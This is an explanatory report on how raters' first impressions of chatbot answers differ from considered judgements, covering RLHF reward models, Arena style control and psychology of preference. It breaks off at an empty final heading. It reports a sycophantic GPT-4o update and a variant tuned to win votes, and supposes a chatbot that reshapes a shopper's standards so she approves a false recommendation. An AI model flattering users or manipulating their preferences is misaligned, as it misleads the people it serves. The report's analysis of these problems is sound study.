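# Stated and Reflective Preferences in Human Evaluation of Model Outputs

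## What raters are asked, and what a considered judgement is

Developers of AI chatbots rely on people to judge which responses are good, a practice researchers call human evaluation. These raters are paid contractors, volunteers on public websites, or customers using the product, and most give their verdict within minutes of reading. Their ratings mostly record first reactions. The same person might reach a different view after checking a claim, discussing the answer with someone, or acting on it and seeing the result.

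Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets to buy. The chatbot recommends one and states confidently that it has 8K. She rates the answer five out of five and orders the set, but when it arrives, she finds that it does not have 8K. If asked to rate the answer again, she would give it a one or a two. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from an experiment with simulated shoppers.

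The answer was the same both times she rated it. According to Liang and colleagues, her earlier rating was a forecast of how the purchase would turn out, based mainly on the answer she was rating. A response can therefore get a high rating by making the rater more optimistic, whether or not the purchase goes well.

### Votes, ratings and thumbs

Much of the data comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, collects such votes. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for one before seeing the models' names. The original site also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes the choice of format to the number of users, some 90,000 by January 2024. It would be hard to get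 them all to apply one grading standard, but anyone can say which of two answers they like better. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to dig into the responses and choose whichever best fits their needs, but leaves them to decide how deep to dig.

Raters who give numerical ratings judge one response at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a five-point scale on which 5 means an answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. The scale combines correctness and clarity in one number, so a rater who has not looked anything up has to guess at part of it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answers also collect ratings of one response at a time, but they are cruder because they allow only two values.

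Developers mix these formats. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors rated responses for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human ratings. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so ranking is a quick way to gather data. The contractors also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as made-up facts. Some other projects ask raters how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced these answers to just a win or loss before training.

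Instructions also vary, even within one project. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They dropped an early question about whether a response was potentially harmful because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. The team also acknowledges that contractors could misread what the asker wanted, since they were judging answers to other people's questions. A contractor who rated the shopper's exchange would also never learn what she later finds out about her television.

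### From votes to scores

Developers use these judgements to rank and train models. Arena serves both purposes, since its votes count towards a public leaderboard and it shares some of the feedback with the companies that make the models.

The usual tool for either job is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns pairwise votes into one strength score per competitor. If A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

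$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

With equal scores the probability is 50%. With a gap of 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, and 1 divided by 1.67 is about 0.60, so A has about a 60% chance of being the preferred one. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters: adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. To fit the model, a statistician looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Arena publishes a normalised version of these scores, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, so a gap of 0.4 in the formula is not 0.4 points on the leaderboard. (An extended formula, with terms for length and formatting, comes up with the arena votes below.)

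Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same formula to single responses. Ouyang and colleagues first had contractors write good answers and trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. They then collected rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts and used these to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how much people will like the response. Last, they adjusted the trained GPT-3 to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

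Training a reward model does not correct the shopper's mistake. Suppose the model scores an honest answer, "none of these sets has 8K", 0.4 above the false one, and so gives it a 60% chance of being chosen. The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is about 0.5 if the shopper picks the honest answer and about 0.9 if she picks the false one. If she picks the false one, training reduces the loss by lowering the honest answer's score and raising the false answer's score. The calculation is the same whether or not she had looked at a specification sheet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns of this case, in which a labeler rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that every response in a comparison may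 be wrong.

Averaging many votes reduces the effect of raters' mistakes only when those mistakes point in different directions. If most visitors to an arena like a confident answer on first reading, more votes just measure that liking more precisely. Data for reward models also offers less to average. An arena compares each model many times, but *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a given response in reward-model data typically appears in only one comparison.

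OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal for an update of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy in combination. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Because several things changed at once, the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

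RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers also train on the result of the check. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify. People's first impressions probably matter most where no such check exists.

### What "stated preference" can mean

The shopper's five out of five was an immediate judgement, meaning a vote or rating that a person gives on first reading a response, before checking it or acting on it. A stated priority is what a person says matters to them in AI responses in general. PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, contains both. Its participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model be, for instance, factual and informative, then rated particular responses from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,396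 of these participants in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* and reported an average importance of 89 for factuality.

The shopper would presumably have put factuality near 100 as well, yet she gave full marks to a false answer. She was sincere and knew her own mind well enough, but she believed the answer and did not know it was false. A mismatch between what people say they value and what they reward may reflect poor self-knowledge, but it may equally reflect a missing fact, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

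A considered judgement, which some writers call a reflective preference, is the judgement a person reaches after more time, information, discussion or experience of the outcome. Like a vote, it is about a particular response. A stated priority is different, because people can set one by moving a slider in a second or two, with as little thought as they give to a vote.

Papers use the phrase "stated preference" to mean different things. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned their model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and the labelers expressed theirs in on-the-spot comparisons. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for the survey answers and call the ratings of responses "revealed" preferences. Scoring a response on a screen therefore counts as stating a preference in one paper and revealing it in the other. The term "revealed" comes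 from economics, where researchers have long contrasted what people report with what they choose in real settings, as *Alignment Revisited* (2025) recounts. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people state their preferences by writing instructions for an AI agent and reveal them by making choices.

"Stated" in the report's title means what a rater reports on the spot, as in Ouyang. From here on, "immediate judgement" means such an on-the-spot report and "stated priority" means a survey answer, even where the cited work uses other terms. "Revealed preference" has its usual meaning in economics, except when discussing a cited work's own wording.

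The shopper revealed a preference for the television, in the economists' sense, by buying it. But the purchase rested on the same false belief as the rating, so watching what people do instead of asking them would not have caught the error. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects more broadly that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI system ought to do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) allows for "deep preferences" that differ from both what people report and how they behave.

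### Time, information, discussion and outcomes

A researcher has to change something about the rater's situation to get a considered judgement, and it matters a good deal what they change. Take the shopper again, before she has ordered anything.

With more time and nothing else, she rereads the answer that evening and perhaps notices that it cites no source for the 8K claim. She may just as well grow fonder of the set. Either way, she can't find out the set's actual resolution by rereading the answer.

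If the rater instead gets information from the manufacturer's specification sheet, she abandons her rating within half a minute.

Discussion is less predictable, because it can change what she wants as well as what she knows. A friend might tell her that she would never see the difference between 8K and 4K from her sofa. If that convinces her, she drops the 8K requirement, and the recommendation looks decent again despite its false claim. But the friend may be persuasive and still be wrong.

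She might instead rate the advice after buying the set and living with it. If she is delighted with the picture after three months, she rates the advice a four. If the set breaks in the third week, she rates it a one, though she might have given the same rating to an honest recommendation followed by bad luck. She also learns little about the two sets she didn't buy. Liang and colleagues therefore separate partial hindsight, which they consider closer to real life, from an "oracle" version in which the evaluator receives full information about the outcome.

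One person can reach several considered judgements of the same answer, some high and some low. Studies outside the laboratory rarely separate the causes of these differences. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated their chatbot conversations, then reconsidered some of the ratings after a later event, such as a booking confirmation, suggested that they had acted on the advice. By then, time had passed, and participants could also have looked things up or seen how the advice turned out. They attributed their revisions to checking sources and reconsidering the options, not to the passage of time alone. This is a reason to expect information to change judgements more than delay does, though eight people's explanations are weak evidence.

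A considered judgement can also be wrong. Whether the set has 8K is a question of fact, and the shopper could think about it for a week and still get it wrong. Whether the answer was a good one for her is harder to settle, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues make no claim about which of a user's two ratings is "correct". She may not even have had a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings express no preference, and that others express a constructed preference, which the rater forms while answering, from whatever is salient at that moment. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly treats reflection as the process by which preferences form. If that is right, the later rating is not necessarily the rater's real opinion, and anyone who trusts it over the first needs a further reason, such as that the shopper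 now knows the television's resolution.

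## Why a first reaction can differ from a considered judgement

The shopper changed her mind because she learned a fact, but judgements can also shift without new information. People give conflicting answers about the same options depending on how they are asked, so part of the gap between a first rating and a later one may come from how each question was asked. Most of the original experiments used gambles, second-hand books or jam, so applying their findings to chatbot answers takes some inference.

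### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets were worth about $3.95 on average. The students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one.

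If choices and prices came from the same underlying preference, students would put the higher price on the bet they chose. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked more for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they asked more for the safe bet only 6% of the time. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later contradicted themselves, so they weren't simply indifferent. Lichtenstein and Slovic then tested 14 students individually, using real winnings. Each student answered in three rounds and was reminded of earlier answers. When these students chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher more than half the time.

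Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downward for the odds, usually by too little. A person choosing between bets has no such starting point. People don't necessarily notice when their prices conflict with their choices. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his answers.

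Someone who sticks to such answers can lose money indefinitely. Suppose he values the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4, but would rather play the safe bet. An experimenter sells him the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for $4. He has lost $2 and owns neither bet, and the experimenter can repeat the same trades.

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded from two decades of such results that people often construct their preferences about important, complex or unfamiliar options only when asked, and that the form of the question helps to shape those preferences.

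Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments around 13 objections, including that participants might behave oddly because psychologists were running the study, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, other researchers eventually eliminated them in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot answers rarely work under any of these conditions.

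Ghafouri and colleagues apply the 1971 result to AI ratings and describe it as a conflict between choosing and scoring on a numerical scale. But the 1971 participants named prices, and Slovic and Lichtenstein had found earlier that ratings of attractiveness behaved much like choices. A closer parallel is a problem about highway safety that Slovic recounts. When asked to choose between two programmes, 67% of respondents picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing number to make the two programmes equally good, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the one that saved more lives. People give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they put a number on a trade-off.

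This suggests that a rater who cares most about accuracy might vote for the more accurate of two AI responses, but give tone and layout more weight when scoring them out of seven. That assumes she can tell which response is more accurate.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Some attributes mean little to people until they have something to compare them with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Those who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller, undamaged one, and although that difference was weak on its own, the shift between the two conditions was clear.

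Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. They therefore judge a single dictionary by its cover, but when they see two, they can compare the number of entries.

Hsee tested this with two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with 70 programs written in a particular computer language instead of 10. Participants said they had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than what the number of programs meant. As he had predicted, the candidate with better grades did better when participants judged one candidate at a time, and the more experienced candidate did better when they compared the two side by side. Hsee (1998) also found that people rated a dinner set of 24 intact pieces above one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately.

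The 1971 gambling participants saw bets side by side when choosing between them but one at a time when pricing them. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* tested the effects of task and presentation separately. Its participants favoured riskier gambles when they saw them one at a time and safer ones when they saw them together, whether they were choosing or setting prices. Some of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing may therefore come from whether people can compare the bets.

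Readers can see at once whether a chatbot's answer is long, tidy or polite. It is harder to notice that it leaves out a drug interaction, unless a second answer mentions one. Pairwise comparison helps reveal such omissions. It helps less when two answers disagree about a fact the reader doesn't know, such as whether a television has 8K, because the reader learns that one answer is wrong but not which. Comparison can also exaggerate differences that readers would never notice in ordinary use, when they see one answer at a time.

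### Ease of reading

People also judge a statement partly by how easily they take it in. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Edge, a science website, describes fluent information as taking very little effort to process, often because it resembles something already familiar. In a 2009 review, Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer argued that many kinds of ease, from a legible typeface to a simple word, influence judgements in similar ways. They discussed effects on how true a statement seems, how much people like something, and how confident they feel.

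A cue as small as text colour can influence whether people judge a statement to be true. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. Participants were somewhat more likely to call the easy-to-read statements true, although colour was unrelated to their accuracy.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that quick judgements of AI responses rely on fluency and coherence, while later ones can take outcomes into account. The shopper's recommendation was probably easy to read, which may have made the 8K claim feel familiar. A human salesman's hesitation can be a useful sign that he is unsure. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so fluency is likely to be a less useful cue to whether it is right.

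Making answers harder to read may not lead people to slow down and judge them more carefully. Alter, Oppenheimer and two colleagues reported in 2007 that students solved more trick questions when the questions were in a hard-to-read font. But Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies, including the original, and found no such benefit. Their result doesn't settle whether statements seem truer when they are easier to read.

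### When two selves want different things

A person's view of the options can change while their aims stay the same, but people can also have conflicting aims. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips while hoping the host will move it. The host sees the empty bowl and refills it.

Their model applies this to a feed of posts or videos. It treats the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to the reflective self, but takes time that would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average.

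Once the reflective self has had enough, the user may still not leave. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which the paper calls "moreishness", and when it does, the user goes straight on to the next one. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average. They bring the reflective self no value and each costs it $W$. The expected length of a session, $T$, and its expected value to the reflective self, $S$, are then

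$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the feed at all, and both values are zero.

Take $\bar{v}=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$. As the content gets more moreish, the formulas give:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items viewed | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
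| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer while their value falls, until the user abruptly quits. An operator who tunes the feed for the longest sessions ends up with a user who gets nothing out of visiting. This happens even if the operator wants to please the user and treats time spent as evidence of pleasure.

Longer sessions can also mean that the user is getting more value. If $p$ stays at zero and better content raises $q$ to 0.875, the user views eight items and gets a value of 8. Eight items at $p=0.75$ were worth only 2, but the operator sees the same session length in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content whose value rises with its moreishness. If the gain in value is large enough, making the content more moreish helps the user up to a point and harms them beyond it.

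A chatbot could lengthen conversations in the same way by ending every answer with a tempting offer to continue. The model fits the shopper less well because she has no inner conflict. She wants 8K both before and after the purchase, and her problem is a false belief. The model also requires that the reflective self correctly predict what a visit will be worth, and the shopper could not make that prediction about her television.

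Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Their model therefore can't justify that assumption, though philosophers have tried to argue for it.

### What gives a considered judgement its authority

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used the term "considered judgements" for moral judgements that people make under conditions favourable to good judgement. He set aside those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People can still revise the remaining judgements by comparing them with general principles and adjusting both until they fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. On this view, a calm first reaction can be a considered judgement, and waiting a week is not enough if the person is still angry.

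Rawls was writing about justice, and the economist John Harsanyi applied a similar idea to preferences in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). A person's manifest preferences are those shown in her behaviour, including any that rest on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The shopper's purchase showed a manifest preference for a television that she did not truly prefer. Harsanyi defended a utilitarianism that adds up the satisfaction of preferences, and he wanted it to count the true ones.

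In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a test that a person could in principle apply to her desires. She brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, then sees which desires she still has. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy and counted the remaining desires as rational.

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want, given that self's circumstances, rather than what she would want for herself. Her own wants may not suit her uninformed self. For instance, she wouldn't want a specification sheet, because she already knows what is on it. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would be hard on his stomach. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

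David Sobel criticized these full-information accounts in a 1994 article. To compare possible lives, the informed person has to know what each is like to live, and some lives depend on never having known the alternatives. If she lives through them in turn, what she learned in one may distort her understanding of the next. If she forgets each before starting another, it is unclear how she could compare them at the end. Sobel also worried that she might see her ordinary self's limited existence as most people see severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

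Connie Rosati (1995) also argued that so much information would change a person's character and concerns, and that the actual person may have no reason to accept the verdict of someone so unlike her.

Railton's version answers part of this, since the informed person is giving advice and need not want the same life for herself. But her advice is only worth having if she cares about what is good for the person she advises, and the theory was meant to explain what is good for that person. A more modest reply is to require only the facts that bear on the decision instead of full information. Those facts may be too little for comparing whole lives, but they seem enough for rating an answer about a television, because reading a specification sheet doesn't turn the shopper into someone else. The objections are more serious when a chatbot advises someone on whether to have children or leave a religion,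 since the choice may change what she cares about.

### When the AI changes the judge

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a formal condition for such cases, which they call reflective endorsement. They write $\tau$ for the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person changed, and $\theta_T$ for her preferences at the time of evaluation, $T$. The quantity

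$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)$$

measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. It is high if she would prefer some readily available revision of what happened, and low if she stands by it. An AI's way of acting passes if her dissatisfaction stays within a set tolerance.

The chatbot's false recommendation fails the condition once the shopper sees the television's picture. But suppose the chatbot talks to her every day after the sale, telling her that resolution hardly matters and that a slim frame is the mark of a good television. Three months later she believes this and is delighted with the set. The recommendation now meets the condition because her dissatisfaction is low, but the chatbot achieved this by changing her standards rather than by giving her better advice.

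Her later approval would be suspect even without those conversations. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak.

Reflective endorsement is only one of their conditions, and two of the others address this case. One of these, epistemic integrity, requires that the AI not increase, on average, the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would rule out the original claim about 8K, provided someone can check it, but not a campaign for slim frames that made no false statements.

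Bounded influence limits how far and how fast an AI may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as what would have happened with minimal intervention. This limit could rule out the campaign, but it could also rule out the influence of a good music teacher, whose pupils end up loving things they once found dull. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. Somebody then has to decide which baseline is appropriate, and therefore which changes are acceptable.

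They acknowledge this, and also that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They discuss a stricter criterion from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which requires an AI's conduct to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences in question. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, and in practice it might seldom allow much else.

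The choice of $T$ also matters. If the set breaks in the third week, the shopper's verdict depends on whether someone asks her in the second week or the fourth. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the measure of dissatisfaction, the tolerance or the baseline, and they report no experiment. Their proposal helps identify the choices to be made but is less useful for settling particular cases.

### When reflection makes a judgement worse

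All of this assumes that careful thought improves a judgement, or at least does no harm. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler challenged that assumption in *Thinking Too Much* (1991). In their study, about 50 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts at *Consumer Reports* had ranked from excellent to poor. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about an unrelated topic. The ratings of students who had not analysed their reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

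Wilson and Schooler argued that people often don't know why they like something. When they have to give reasons, they pick ones that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their liking to match those reasons. A student who can describe a jam's lumps more easily than its flavour may start to judge it by the lumps.

Expert rankings are a debatable standard for jam preferences, since a student who enjoys the lowest-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) used people's own satisfaction instead. Students picked a poster to take home, and those who first analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over an art print. A few weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had deliberated less.

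The effect of giving reasons depends on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) replicated the harm when people judged how much others would like certain advertisements, but found that giving reasons helped with factual estimates. In a large replication, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no advantage in making complex choices after a distraction rather than after conscious thought, contrary to a 2006 report by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues. Nieuwenstein's team also analyzed earlier studies, and their analysis suggested that the positive results came mainly from small samples. These findings count against relying on distraction, but they don't show whether writing down reasons distorts a preference.

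When a rater reflects on AI responses, it matters what she is reflecting on. If she has to explain why one draft of a condolence letter moves her more than another, she may end up rewarding the features that are easiest to name, such as length or structure. This is less likely when she explains how she checked a fact, such as a television's resolution.

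## What arena votes show about length and formatting

When two answers appear side by side, a visitor can see which one is longer or has more headings before reading either. Arena votes favour these features, as would be expected if they sway first reactions. Voters on Arena and on a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI have tended to pick the longer answer. The reason is harder to determine because a longer answer often contains more information.

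### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, Arena's ranking puzzled some of its followers because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested they should. In August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* offered an explanation. LMSYS, which then ran the site, had introduced style control, a way of estimating how models would rank if their answers did not differ in chosen style features.

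The method adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula. For every vote, LMSYS counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in both answers, along with their headings, list items and bold passages. It then took the difference in each count as a share of the total:

$$z = \frac{\text{count}_A - \text{count}_B}{\text{count}_A + \text{count}_B}$$

Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens is barely longer than one of 500, and $z$ is about 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and $z$ is 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS rescaled these values so that it could compare features with one another, and put them into the formula:

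$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left[(s_A - s_B) + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{headings}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{bold}}\right]}}$$

Each $\gamma$ is a single number, shared by all models, that measures how much an advantage in that feature adds to an answer's chances of winning the vote. LMSYS estimated the $\gamma$s and the strength scores together, then ranked the models by strength alone.

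In an invented example that leaves out the rescaling, model A is stronger than model B by 0.10, and the length coefficient is 0.6. A writes 600 words and B writes 300, so the normalised difference is 300 divided by 900, or one third. The length term adds 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.20, which raises the total to 0.30 and A's predicted win rate from 52.5% to 57.4%. If A's answers were always twice as long as B's, the ordinary formula would put its lead at about 0.30, three times its lead under style control.

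LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with these results:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

For two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in rescaled length raises the win rate from 50% to about 56%. The same advantage in bold text raises it to only about 50.5%. Controlling for length reduces the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031. Answers with more lists are usually longer, and the extra length accounts for most of the apparent appeal of lists. Controlling for formatting hardly changes the length coefficient.

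The adjustment moved some models a long way. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to 11th and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell from sixth to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. (Models share a rank when the votes cannot separate them.) The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. The results also depended on which features LMSYS counted as style, so there is no single ranking with style removed. Claude 3 Opus reached only 14th when the formula controlled for length alone, but eighth when it controlled for formatting alone. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose two places with the length control and fell three with the formatting control.

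All of these models are now old, but style control is still in use. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the leaderboard for models that search the web would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, without style control, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. The announcement suggests that style control was already the default elsewhere. In 2026, a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the style-controlled table for text, and Arena staff updated the table by hand.

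Arena has since used the same method to correct for biases unrelated to style. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. When Arena started counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the formula.

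### Emojis, tone and the Llama 4 variant

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the version that visitors had been voting on for Arena's leaderboard was a different one, labelled "experimental" and tuned to win votes. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons and added the version that Meta had released, which ranked far lower. It also tightened its rules, and by April 2026 its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* limited the leaderboard to models that are generally available to the public.

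Two weeks after the statement, Arena extended style control to emojis and tone, calling this sentiment control. It counted the emojis in each response and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation into five levels, from very negative to very positive. When the ranking formula accounted for these features, the experimental Llama 4 model and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more neutrally, rose. Some of the Llama variant's success therefore seems to be associated with its emojis and tone. How much is uncertain, because Meta may have changed other things about the model.

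Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and negative ones in 78%. These are raw win rates, so the pattern could also arise if better models happened to be more cheerful. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects that many of them were replies to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. A harsh tone is most of what makes such a reply good, so a formula that subtracts the effect of tone also subtracts some of the effect of quality.

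### Votes on other platforms and other features

Scale AI launched its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Users of the company's chat application are occasionally offered a second answer from a different model and asked to pick between the two without knowing which model wrote which. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) shows that, before any controls, an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from ninth to fifth.

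Slow answers also did better. Scale AI suggested that people might take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but said that some unmeasured difference between the answers could also explain the result.

Neither leaderboard's formula includes a measure of what the answers say. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) included several in its analysis of about 5,200 comparisons from Arena's early public data, which covered ten kinds of request as well as unsafe ones. GPT-4 Turbo rated both answers on properties such as clarity, relevance, politeness and the number of errors, while the researchers measured length by counting words. They fitted a separate regression on all 29 properties for each kind of request, to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest.

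When people asked for advice, rich information, length and good formatting helped an answer most. Length ranked first in small talk and discussions of values, and second for questions of knowledge, after having no severe errors. It was not in the top three for creative writing, where voters cared most about novelty.

Voters were fairly tolerant of mistakes. An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival had about a 63% chance of winning, averaged over all kinds of request. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so avoiding minor errors did not help. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning. Some human voters may have noticed errors and forgiven them, but many probably did not notice them.

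The regressions also control for information and errors, so they suggest that length helps even when it adds no measured content. This conclusion depends on how well GPT-4 Turbo measured the content. Four members of the team checked a sample and agreed with 93% of its ratings on basic properties and 85% of the errors it detected. If GPT-4 Turbo overlooked something useful in a long answer, the benefit would appear in the regression as an effect of length.

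Li and colleagues also found that admitting a limitation was among the three properties that least helped an answer win votes in every group of requests they highlighted. When people revealed an opinion in their question, supporting that opinion helped the most. This fits the idea that voters like confident, agreeable answers. But chatbots of that period often mentioned their limits while declining to help, so voters may have been reacting to the refusal.

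Citations also make an answer look well researched. In *Search Arena* (2025), Mihran Miroyan, Tsung-Han Wu and colleagues collected about 24,000 conversations with chatbots that search the web, and about 12,000 votes on them. Voters favoured answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims attached to them. Voters can see the number of links at a glance, but they have to open them to check whether they support the answer. Some would presumably have chosen differently after checking, though the votes alone cannot show how many.

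### The same words, shown at once

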